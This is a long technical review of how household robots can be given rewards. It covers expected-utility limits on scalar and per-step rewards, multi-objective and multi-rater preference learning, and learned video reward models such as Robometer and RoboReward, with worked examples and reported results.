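In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities arise from maximising a scalar reward (a single number). One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by occasional human inspection. To keep its total reward high, the robot would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where they are, predict messes from conversation and encourage young children to make fewer of them. This is a claim about abilities, and it could be true of a robot that nobody wants at home. However, Silver and colleagues also say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and that human feedback can convey goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind.

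Expected-utility theory provides a stronger argument than theirs. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to whole trajectories and to gambles between them. The theory asks four things of a household's preferences:

- Completeness: for any two options, the household prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: its preference between two options stays the same if each is mixed with the same chance of some third option.
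- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four hold, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantees a utility u, one number for each trajectory, such that the household always prefers the option with the higher average u. This is true for any number of objectives, and u doesn't have to be a weighted sum. It could be the lower of that evening's scores for tidiness and care, which gives C a 4 and gives A, B and the coin flip a 0. To turn u into a reward, an engineer can reward the agent at each step with the change in u, much as DeepMind did with its agents in the simulated playhouse. So anyone who says that chores have too many objectives for one number needs to explain which of the four conditions a reasonable household would break.

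However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward can depend on the latest step alone only if preferences meet a fifth condition. Under this condition, adding the same step to the start of two possible futures may weaken the household's preference between them but cannot reverse it. The worse-score rule breaks this condition because what the household wants next depends on what the robot has already done.

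*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with a per-step reward, and one of its examples can be adapted to a kitchen. A family wants the glasses in one cupboard and the plates in the other, and doesn't mind which is which. Suppose the reward for putting away plates ignores where the glasses went, and both acceptable arrangements earn the same total. The two unacceptable arrangements (everything on the left, everything on the right) then have the same combined total as the two acceptable ones. At least one of them must therefore score as high as an acceptable arrangement, or higher. The problem disappears if the score can depend on history, in this case where the glasses went.

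The table shows which limits go away when a score may depend on the whole attempt.

| What the household wants | One reward per step | One score per whole attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A good result each evening on whichever objective is worse | No | Yes |
| A reliable result in preference to a gamble with a slightly higher average | No | Yes |
| Glasses and plates in separate cupboards, either way round | No | Yes |
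| The quickest method that breaks something on at most one evening in ten | No | No |
| No added risk of injury, however small, for any gain in tidiness | No | No |
| Nothing that is impossible to undo, in any home | No | Only if the record shows what is possible to undo |

A single score cannot express the limit on breakages because the limit violates independence. Suppose a quick method breaks something at 15 dinners in 100 and a slow one at 5 in 100. The quick method is over the limit, so the household prefers the slow one. Then the family starts eating out every other evening. The quick method now causes breakages on only 7.5 evenings in 100, which is within the limit, and the household prefers it. No utility for single evenings can produce this switch. A defender of expected utility could reply that the household is confused, and that it should decide how bad a broken glass is and stick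 to that. This seems right for glasses, but a limit set by a landlord or a doctor may be a real requirement.

The rule about injuries violates continuity because it ranks any gamble with a chance of injury below a safe but untidy evening. A very large penalty for injuries approximates this rule in practice. Preferences can also violate completeness, because people may find some options incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent such options, although a method could let people say that they find them incomparable.

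The theorem guarantees that a suitable score exists, but not that anyone can learn it or train a robot on it. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found none that was both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise. They suspect that the most expressive ones, such as an arbitrary score for the whole trajectory, are intractable in general.

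### The reply from multi-objective researchers

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue for vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. Their case rests partly on the mathematics above, which shows that weighted sums miss compromises like policy C and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. A history-dependent utility solves the problem with compromises but not the one with strict priorities.

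The point about changing priorities matters more for a home. If a robot receives only the combined score, it does not learn how its behaviour affects speed and care separately. When guests are due in half an hour and speed suddenly matters most, it has to learn again from a new reward. A robot that keeps the objectives separate can prepare policies for several trade-offs in advance and switch between them immediately. If something goes wrong, it can also report which trade-off it made, whereas a robot with a single score can report only that the chosen action scored highest.

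The two groups disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case that may not carry over to other problems. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a vector of length one. They concede that an agent with a single reward might develop separate internal signals, as animals did through evolution, but think it is more practical to design those signals in.

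Much of this dispute is about when to combine the objectives. A multi-objective robot still needs a rule for choosing one action, and if that rule is a utility function, the result is again a single number. Silver and Sutton (2025) moved some way towards this position in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They sketch a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs one number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it could combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination over time using the user's feedback. This could in principle handle the early guests, provided the network has learned what "we're in a hurry" should change. The paper does not test the proposal experimentally.

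### One score for several people

So far the household has had a single set of preferences. Now suppose half the people comparing clips favour speed and half favour care, and the two groups value three clips as follows.

| Clip | Value to those who favour speed | Value to those who favour care | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and rough | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow and careful | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Compromise | 8 | 8 | 8 |

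Every pair of clips splits the raters evenly, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. Equal scores imply that the raters are indifferent, which they are not, and don't show which clip has the highest average value. An uneven split creates a different problem. If 55% of raters favour speed and all raters compare only the quick and careful clips, the quick one scores 0.2 higher. The gap is small, but a policy that maximises the score will be quick and rough every time.

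Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the cause hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. Here it is the rater's group, but it could also be which objective one person had in mind, or whether the baby was asleep that day. They prove that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other options. The Borda count is an old voting rule with well-known oddities.

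The ranking depends on which other clips people compared. Adding a mediocre attempt that both groups value at 5 puts the compromise first, because everyone prefers the compromise to it, while only half prefer the quick clip to it and only half prefer the careful clip. Adding a person's own demonstration instead, which both groups value at 9, puts the compromise last of the original three, because the compromise always loses to the demonstration while the other two each beat it half the time.

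Borda counts also don't reflect how strongly people prefer one option to another. If eight people in ten slightly prefer to have peanuts out with the drinks and the other two are allergic, putting out peanuts still gets the higher count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ordinary training does recover it if the hidden context makes people's values vary in the same way for every option, which is plausible when the variation comes from careless mistakes but not when it comes from allergies. Raters may also gain by answering dishonestly, for example by marking down a decent compromise so that their favourite wins.

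Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each option. In one version, the model gives each option a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. Take a clip with a mean of 0, facing one with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1. If the weaker clip's spread is also 1, it wins 8% of the time, and if its spread is 3, it wins 26%. Clips that win and lose more surprisingly than their average suggests therefore get a large spread. More data doesn't make this spread shrink, because it represents disagreement and not a lack of evidence. A second version assigns probabilities to a list of possible scores, so it can represent a clip that half the raters love and half hate.

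Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which raters had judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Without labels showing which standard applied, the first version attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context, compared with 11% for the helpfulness data alone and 23% for the harmlessness data alone. They then scored answers cautiously, using a value near the bottom of each answer's predicted range. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the second version preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time with cautious scoring and 32% without it, compared with 25% for an ordinary model. With cautious scoring, the second version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

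A household could use the same approach to avoid attempts that some of its members would hate, but it would need varied comparisons. With only the three clips in the table, every pair splits evenly. Equal means would give that result whatever the spreads are, so the household could not estimate the spreads from these comparisons.

### Several reward functions from rankings

Rankings can distinguish a divided crowd from an indifferent one, even when the two look the same in pairwise comparisons. If people rank the three clips from best to worst, those who favour speed answer quick, compromise, careful, and those who favour care answer the reverse. An indifferent crowd would produce all six possible orders about equally often.

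In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used rankings to learn several reward functions at once. In their main example, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, so other fruit may fall off. The top shelf has some space but is for cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but is for toys. People disagree about the best choice, and a single reward learned from all their rankings is likely to fail.

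The method assumes M reward functions, each producing an unknown share of the answers. To rank clips under one of these functions, a person is assumed to pick a favourite as in the Bradley-Terry model, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. The learner estimates the reward functions and their shares together, without knowing who gave which answer. Myers and colleagues point out that labelling the data by person would not be enough, because a normally timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. Their theory guarantees that the learner can eventually separate the functions from rankings of K clips if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, so rankings of six clips are enough for two functions.

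In simulations with pairs of artificial raters, the typical error of a single reward function stayed roughly constant over 15 rankings, while the error of the two-function model fell. For the banana task, 26 people worked in pairs, ranking clips from 351 recorded robot movements. Early on, the learner predicted rankings better when it asked about the most informative clips, but after 15 rankings, choosing clips at random worked nearly as well. Myers and colleagues did not train the real robot on the learned rewards, which they considered infeasible and unsafe. The method also requires the number of reward functions to be specified in advance, and ranking six clips takes longer than comparing two.

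Even if a robot learned two people's reward functions perfectly, it would still need a way to combine them to decide where to put a banana. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a description of each user from that user's answers and feed it to the reward model, so that each person gets a separate score. Separate scores work for a bedroom with one occupant, but a family shares one fruit shelf. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a group and all its members follow expected-utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. His theorem does not supply the weights, so the family has to decide how much each person's preferences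 count.

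## Learning a separate score for each objective

A robot needs separate scores for speed and care before a family can decide how much each should count. Several recent methods learn such scores by asking people about one objective at a time. A rater who watches a fast, rough attempt and a slow, gentle one can easily say that the first is faster and the second is gentler, without having to decide which is better overall.

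### Comparing attempts on named axes

In Freeform Preference Learning, a method from Torne and colleagues, a rater watches two complete attempts side by side. The rater names an axis in ordinary words, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and marks which attempt is better on it or marks a tie. The rater then does the same for other axes. Training ignores ties.

One reward model learns all the axes. It is a vision-language model, meaning a model trained on images and text that can answer questions about what it sees. It receives frames from the robot's cameras and a question asking for the score on a given axis. Because the axis arrives as text, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same thing, so raters don't have to agree on a vocabulary. The score of a trajectory τ on an axis l is a sum over its moments:

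r(τ, l) = g(o₁, l) + g(o₁, o₂, l) + … + g(o₁, …, o_T, l)

Here g is the network's output after processing every observation up to that moment. The score can therefore depend on what happened earlier in the attempt, unlike a reward based only on the latest step.

The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied once for each axis l₁ to l_K that the rater judged:

loss = −Σₖ log σ(r(better attempt on lₖ, lₖ) − r(worse attempt on lₖ, lₖ))

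where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Suppose the model gives attempt A a speed of 2 and a care of 0, and attempt B a speed of 1 and a care of 3. If the rater says that A was faster and B gentler, the loss is 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36. The two answers don't pull against each other, as they would if both had to fit a single score.

The policy does not maximise a sum of these scores. Instead, the reward model scores every recorded attempt on every axis, and the policy learns to reproduce the actions of each attempt when given its scores:

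loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, l₁, r(τ, l₁), …, l_K, r(τ, l_K))

where aₜ and sₜ are the action and the situation at step t. A clumsy attempt is still useful, because it teaches the policy what low care looks like. To get good behaviour, someone then asks the policy for high scores. The raw scores have no natural scale, so Torne and colleagues rescale them until 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and write them into the robot's instruction as text. An instruction to plate toast, for example, includes a number for speed and another for hygiene.

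The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Raters compare pairs of recorded attempts on several axes.
2. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.
3. The researchers, or a program that merges synonyms, choose a short list of axes for the policy.
4. The policy trains on all recorded attempts, labelled with their scores.
5. The robot makes new attempts, which join the recordings.

### Results on a real robot arm

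Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm. In the simplest, the arm puts a cube into one of three bowls, and the requested scores determine which. In the second, it folds a pair of shorts three times. In the third, it moves toast from a tray to a plate, preferably with a spatula. In the last, it sets out two plates, a cup and cutlery, and the position of the small plate determines how formal the setting is.

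The table compares the success rates of Freeform Preference Learning and four other methods, based on 20 attempts per method. One imitates all the demonstrations, and another also imitates the robot's own successful attempts. The remaining two learn a single score from overall preferences and then train the policy in the same way as Freeform Preference Learning. One of these uses the same number of compared pairs as Freeform Preference Learning, and the other uses several times more, so that the number of individual judgements is roughly equal.

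| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation plus successes | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, similar number of judgements | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The headline gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between success rates of 75% and 37%. Against the best alternative on each task, the average gain is 30 points. The cube task favours the new method because a single overall score cannot specify which bowl to use, so the alternatives should succeed at close to the chance rate of 33%. Without that task, the gain over imitation plus successes is 33 points. On the shorts task, the difference between 11 and 6 successes in 20 trials could partly be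 luck.

Even so, the toast result is hard to dismiss. Raters asked for an overall preference faced pairs in which one attempt used the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and the other used the spatula but dropped the toast. Their answers were noisy, and about 1,500 of them raised success only from 0% to 10%. When raters were asked about hygiene and plating separately, they no longer had to weigh one against the other.

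There is less evidence about care. Torne and colleagues observed that methods trained only on success put the tableware in the right places but often dropped the plates, and that their own policy also improved in such respects. They did not report how often each method dropped a plate. Raters judged carefulness and damage when comparing table settings, but the example instruction for this task mentions only formality and good placement of the four kinds of item. If the policy handled plates more gently, it may have done so because raters marked down the placement of plates that landed hard.

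### Combining and steering behaviour

The method was also tested on two simulated tasks, with three training runs each. In one, a robot arm had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded 84% of the time, and learning from the same number of overall preference judgements succeeded 79% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. A third method, which averaged the separate scores and trained the policy to imitate high-scoring attempts more strongly, succeeded only 18% of the time. On this task, how the policy used the scores mattered far more than whether there were several.

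The other task was to put a nut on the right-hand of two pegs quickly. The demonstrations included fast and slow attempts for the left peg but only slow ones for the right. A policy trained with separate scores for speed and peg always succeeded and took 253 steps on average, while policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390. The policy with separate scores had combined the speed of the fast left-peg demonstrations with the destination of the right-peg ones. A household robot would benefit from the same ability if it had learned to be gentle with glasses and quick with cushions, and now had to be gentle with cushions because a cat was asleep on them. It would have to generalise much further than the policy did in the peg task.

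The researchers then changed the target to the left peg without retraining the policy. It again succeeded every time, in 242 steps. Policies with a single score also switched pegs, in at least 96% of attempts, but they remained slow.

Requesting high scores on every objective leaves the trade-off unspecified when objectives conflict. If no recorded attempt was both very fast and very gentle, a request for both is unlike anything in training, and how the network extrapolates determines which one suffers. Torne and colleagues list the choice of target scores as an open problem. They also note that the policy accepts only the objectives it was trained with, so a family that wants to add one has to retrain it.

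*PrefPI* (2026) suggests that retraining for one new preference could require little labelled data. In simulation, the method raised a general-purpose robot policy's speed score by a factor of 1.83 while keeping success above 90%. In another test, 150 labelled attempts were enough for a policy to finish its task nearly twice as fast. However, the method trained for one preference at a time, and a success rate would not show whether the faster policy had become rougher.

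### Allowing raters to answer "incomparable"

A household may not want to name axes for every pair of clips. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less demanding form of feedback. The rater sees two attempts and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable, meaning that each is better in some respect. Christiano and colleagues' system discarded incomparable pairs, although they show exactly where objectives conflict.

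To learn from these answers, Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model. Each attempt has a hidden utility for each of d objectives, and δ₁ to δ_d are the differences between the first attempt's utilities and the second's. Each answer gets a number:

- First is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- Second is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- Equal: α
- Incomparable: γ × √((δ₁ − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²) + β, where m is the average of the differences

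The probability of an answer is the exponential of its number divided by the sum of all four exponentials. α and β represent how readily the rater answers "equal" and "incomparable" in general, and γ represents how sensitive the rater is to conflict between objectives. The number for "incomparable" grows as the score differences between the two attempts vary more across objectives, as they do when one attempt is faster but less careful.

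With two objectives, speed and care, and with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Advantage of first attempt (speed, care) | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (5, 0.5) | 38% | 0% | 4% | 58% |

The first three rows seem reasonable, but in the last row the most likely answer is "incomparable" even though the first attempt is better on both objectives. This happens because the formula measures how much the differences vary, regardless of whether they have the same sign. Keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents this with two objectives, but with four or more, no value of γ both prevents it and meets the model's basic requirements.

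Training is harder too. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between two totals, so it has a single valley, and a program that keeps lowering the loss will reach the bottom. Drago and colleagues prove that no sensible model of the four answers has this property once there are two or more objectives. In the table, the loss for the answer "incomparable" is 0.20 when the differences are (2, −2), and by symmetry also when they are (−2, 2), but it is 1.54 halfway between, at (0, 0). A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so this loss has at least two valleys, and training may settle in a poor one. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. They found a procedure that reaches the best solution for two objectives, but the problem is open for three.

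Even a perfect fit would not fully determine the score for each objective, because the probabilities depend only on the total of the utility differences and their spread. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities share the same total and spread, so a robot could learn how good each attempt is in total and how much its objectives conflict without learning which attempt was more careful. With two objectives, it can separate them, but it can't determine the scale of the conflict or tell which objective is speed and which is care. The method also requires the number of objectives in advance, and it assumes that "incomparable" signals a conflict, when a real rater might press that button because a cupboard door blocked the view.

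The four answers therefore seem a poor substitute for named axes, but might work well alongside them. Raters could give one quick answer per pair and name axes only for the pairs they found incomparable. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a robot.

### One reward model for each rater

Another option is to give each objective its own rater. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each rater, or "teacher", using only that rater's comparisons. They note that an ordinary user can judge whether a robot placed an object correctly, but it may take an expert to judge whether the grip was stable. Mixing their answers would dilute the expert's knowledge.

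The system then trains a set of policies, six in the main comparison, each on a different weighted sum of the learned rewards. All the policies share their recorded experience. After each round of comparisons, the system recalculates all the rewards in that record so that no policy trains on outdated scores. Adikari and colleagues offer the whole set for each person to choose from, instead of picking one compromise between the teachers.

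In tests with programs as teachers, the method came closest to the results of training on the true rewards. Agents trained on everyone's pooled comparisons or on the average of the learned rewards made almost no progress. The four tests used a simulated lander, two running robots and a robot arm closing a drawer. In each, one teacher favoured progress and the other favoured smooth, low-effort movement. The drawer task, the closest to a chore, had the least accurate reward models. Their agreement with the true ranking of whole attempts was 0.35, compared with about 0.9 for the runners.

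The scoring also favours a set of policies over a single policy. For each teacher, Adikari and colleagues recorded the result of the policy that served that teacher best, so different policies could satisfy different teachers. This standard measure makes sense when each person uses a robot separately. But a family eating dinner together has to share one policy, and the set may not include some compromises the family would prefer, because every policy in it maximises a weighted sum.

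*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human rater with a language model, which compared attempts by a simulated four-legged robot on three objectives: keeping to a commanded speed, staying stable and moving smoothly. The researchers checked the model's comparisons against hand-written rewards on 100 pairs of attempts.

| How the language model judged | Speed | Stability | Smoothness | Overall |
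|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement | – | – | – | 63% |
| Three judgements from one prompt | 67% | 67% | 98% | – |
| A separate prompt for each objective, asked several times | 88% | 76% | 98% | – |

The overall judgement was compared with the full hand-written reward and the others with only part of it, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer, and the rise between them suggests that judging one objective at a time helps even a language model. Policies trained on all three scores matched or beat policies trained on an expert's reward, and reached nearly twice the return of policies trained on the best pair of scores.

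Asking about one objective at a time probably works for chores too, but the language model's answers may be less accurate. It received numbers from a simulator, and its instructions defined smoothness largely as smaller changes between successive actions, so it could judge smoothness mostly by arithmetic. No sensor measures how tidy a table looks. Chen and colleagues also found that the exact weights barely affected performance, provided speed and stability counted for more than smoothness. But the objectives in walking largely support each other, since a robot that keeps stumbling can't keep its speed. The weights would matter more at the dinner table, where speed and care conflict.

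### Choosing the weights while the robot works

Separate scores let a household change its priorities without retraining, but someone has to translate a situation, such as a baby being asleep, into numerical weights. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Promptable Behaviors*. Their simulated robot searched houses for objects, with separate rewards for saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects and staying safe. During training, each attempt used a random set of weights, which the policy received as an input, so it learned to behave suitably for any weighting. For a search at midnight near a sleeping child, *Promptable Behaviors* suggests weights of 0 for time, 0.3 for exploring and 0.7 for safety.

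The study tested three ways to infer a user's weights. It compared the inferred weights with weights chosen by experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions.

| What the user provides | Similarity to experts' weights | How often people preferred the matching behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single attempts | 0.36 | 55% |
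| 25 comparisons between groups of two attempts | 0.94 | 65% |
| One sentence, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.61 | 60% |

For comparison, equal weights on all five objectives would score 0.63 against an expert who split the weight evenly between two of them. The right-hand column is more informative. It shows how often people who saw a scenario and two attempts, one using the weights inferred for that scenario and one using the weights for another, picked the attempt that matched. The best method reached only 65%, while guessing would give 50%. Either the inferred weights were still inaccurate or changing them did not change the behaviour enough for people to notice. Priorities also affected whether the robot finished the job. It found the object in 68% of searches when it prioritised exploration and in 50% when it prioritised safety.

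Language models have improved greatly since then, and *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses them more ambitiously. A vision-language model describes what the robot's camera shows, including the room type, the lighting and any people. A language model turns a user's remarks into written rules, such as keeping away from people in the kitchen, and stores them where the user can read and edit them. A second language model picks the rules that apply and converts them into four weights for a short path, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. A policy that already accepts such weights then drives the robot.

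This method was tested on a real wheeled robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs per setting. In the kitchen, a request to stay away from people raised the average distance from 1.4 to 2.0 metres. A request for efficiency shortened the path from 3.3 to 3.0 metres, but the average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. The trip would have taken about 33 seconds instead of 14, so asking for "efficiency", which here meant a short path, would not have helped a person in a hurry.

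Twenty-four people rated the written rules over 6 out of 7 for both language models tested. They judged the rules and explanations without seeing the robot follow them, so the study doesn't show that they would have liked how it moved. Describing the scene took almost 10 seconds on average and computing the weights took another 3, so a robot could cross much of a kitchen before it adjusted to a child coming in. The driving policy still avoids collisions during this delay. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the weights can also change suddenly if the vision-language model falsely detects a person or misses one.

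A more basic problem arises when two people disagree. If a new remark contradicts a stored rule, the system replaces the old rule with a new one, so in a shared home the last person to speak would set the trade-off for everyone. Sethuraman and colleagues think the robot should ask the user before changing the rules in such cases. This seems right, but the robot would also need to know whose rule it was about to delete.

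### Missing axes, rating time and faulty scores

Separate scores cover only the objectives that somebody has named. In most of these systems the researchers named them, with three for the walking robot, five for the search task and four for the wheeled robot. Freeform Preference Learning let raters choose their own axes for only one of its four real tasks, plating toast, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they also did so for the shorts task. The toast raters used 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics, and the policy trained on five axes. This suggests that people readily name things an engineer might forget, such as hygiene. But they name what the videos bring to mind, so if no recorded attempt left the toaster on, nobody would think to add an axis for it.

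Scores for unusual objectives are also hard to test. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a set of simulated tests for personal preferences, covers 37 preferences, such as placing a mug with its handle facing outward, and 18 combinations of them. It leaves out open-ended preferences that a program can't measure, including many that households have.

Rating effort grows more slowly than the number of axes because the rater watches each pair of videos only once. For the toast task, 295 pairs produced 1,477 judgements, or about five per pair. Each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall preference, so a pair took about 2.7 times as long to rate. Having many chores may add more effort than having many axes. Each real task needed 239 to 325 compared pairs, and Torne and colleagues did not test whether a carefulness score learned from setting tables also works for plating toast.

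Using a separate rater for each objective makes the work easier to divide but increases the total. Adikari and colleagues used 3,900 comparisons per rater by default. In a small trial with people, two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes. At that pace, 3,900 would take nearly ten hours. Their simulated runner still learned adequately from 260, which would take about 40 minutes. That is a plausible amount to ask of a family, but the runner had only two objectives and did not have to handle objects such as dishes.

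Each score can also have its own errors. Torne and colleagues argue that adding scores together makes a policy more likely to exploit them. Their policy has some protection because it imitates recorded attempts instead of searching freely for whatever scores highest, but the scores can still be wrong. For the table task, the reward model received every twentieth camera frame, at 128 by 128 pixels and without sound. A plate can hit the table between two of these frames. A rater who watched the full video might have marked that attempt as careless, and training could then only link the rating to something visible in the frames the model received, such as the arm's speed or the plate's final position.

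Systems that maximise the learned scores directly have less protection. Adikari and colleagues tested an older method that also learned a separate reward for each teacher but then kept those rewards fixed. On one of the running robots, it improved at first and then steadily got worse. They attribute this decline to the policy moving into situations that the rewards had never covered, which can also happen with a single learned reward. Separate scores do make the fault easier to find. If the care score keeps rising while the family finds more chipped plates, the family knows which score to correct and can do so without collecting new comparisons about speed.

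## Scoring a chore's progress from video

All the methods described so far need people to judge attempts at each new chore. Developers train a general-purpose reward model once, on videos of many robots doing many tasks, and then use it for tasks that were not in the training data. The model takes camera frames and an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and returns a score for the task's progress, its success, or both. This could spare a household hundreds of comparisons. But the score can reflect only what the videos and their labels contain, and the labels are mostly about getting the task done.

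### Robometer's three losses

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, assembled 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people working in kitchens. About 80% come from collections of expert demonstrations. Another 13% come from collections that mix successes with failures, and simulators produced nearly three-quarters of those. The researchers then trained a fairly small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to make three predictions, each with its own loss:

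loss = progress loss + preference loss + success loss

For a successful demonstration, the progress label of each frame is the time elapsed over the total time:

p_t = t / T

A frame ten seconds into a 40-second video of a robot putting a mug in the sink is labelled 0.25. The model assigns a probability to each of ten levels between 0 and 1, and the progress score is the probability-weighted average of those levels.

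The success label is 0 until the robot finishes the task and 1 afterwards. Operators often keep recording after the task is done, so the researchers watched ten videos from each source and marked when the robot finished, typically 80–95% of the way through.

A failed attempt has no obvious progress label, because nobody has recorded how far it got at each moment. The preference loss makes failures usable anyway. The model receives two videos and one instruction, and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

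- A success and a failure at the same task. The success should win.
- Videos of two different tasks. The video that matches the instruction should win, and the other gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- A successful video and a copy in which part of it plays backwards, so that the mug comes back out of the sink. The original should win, and the copy's progress label falls during the rewind.

Robometer's classifier processes both videos together, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would score each one separately. When used on a robot, Robometer scores one video at a time, so the comparisons affect the reward only through what the network learned from them.

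Liang and colleagues tested the model on new scenes at three universities, using two main measures. The first is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. The second, Kendall's τ, measures how consistently successful attempts at a task end with higher scores than partly successful ones, and partly successful ones end with higher scores than failures. It equals the number of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, so guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

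| What Robometer trained on | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons as well, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons that include failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time hardly changes, while the ranking score doubles. A model can therefore order the frames of successful videos almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising failure. The ranking score also depends on the format of the comparison, and fell from 0.64 to 0.33 when the researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss instead. Even the best version scores failures only 0.32 lower than successes on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

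The researchers also used Robometer to improve a pretrained policy on a real robot arm. Its success predictions ended each attempt automatically, and people only had to reset the scene. Success on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. Success on a two-stage task rose from 20% to 70%. For that task, another vision-language model split the work into stages, and Robometer determined when to move to the next one. With RoboReward, an earlier model, the same procedure reached 55% on the single-stage task and 20% on the two-stage task, partly because RoboReward often assigned the highest score when the robot handled the wrong object. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

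Robometer can also detect failures. On 100 attempts at seven tasks, its F1 score averaged 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. Missed failures and false alarms both lower this score. Robometer scored lowest on folding a towel, at 0.58.

### RoboReward's artificial failures

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, in which a model gives each attempt a single score when it ends, from 1 (no change towards the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). A 3 means that the robot made good progress but violated a major requirement or several requirements, and a 4 means that only one minor requirement is missing. In simulation, policies trained on a learned progress score did much better than those trained on a learned judgement of success or failure, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale. People also find five levels easier to apply consistently.

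Most public robot videos show successes, so the researchers created failures from existing videos. For some examples, they changed the instruction paired with the video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. Language models wrote these instructions, and a vision-language model checked the scores. For other examples, the researchers kept the original instruction but cut the video short, so that the pepper never reaches the pot. The 45,072 training examples also include real successes and failures that people had scored.

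Lee and colleagues then tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 examples whose scores people had verified. The larger RoboReward model, which has 8 billion parameters, came first with an average error of 0.67 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, came 11th with 0.91. No model was accurate everywhere, and RoboReward's error rose to 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot.

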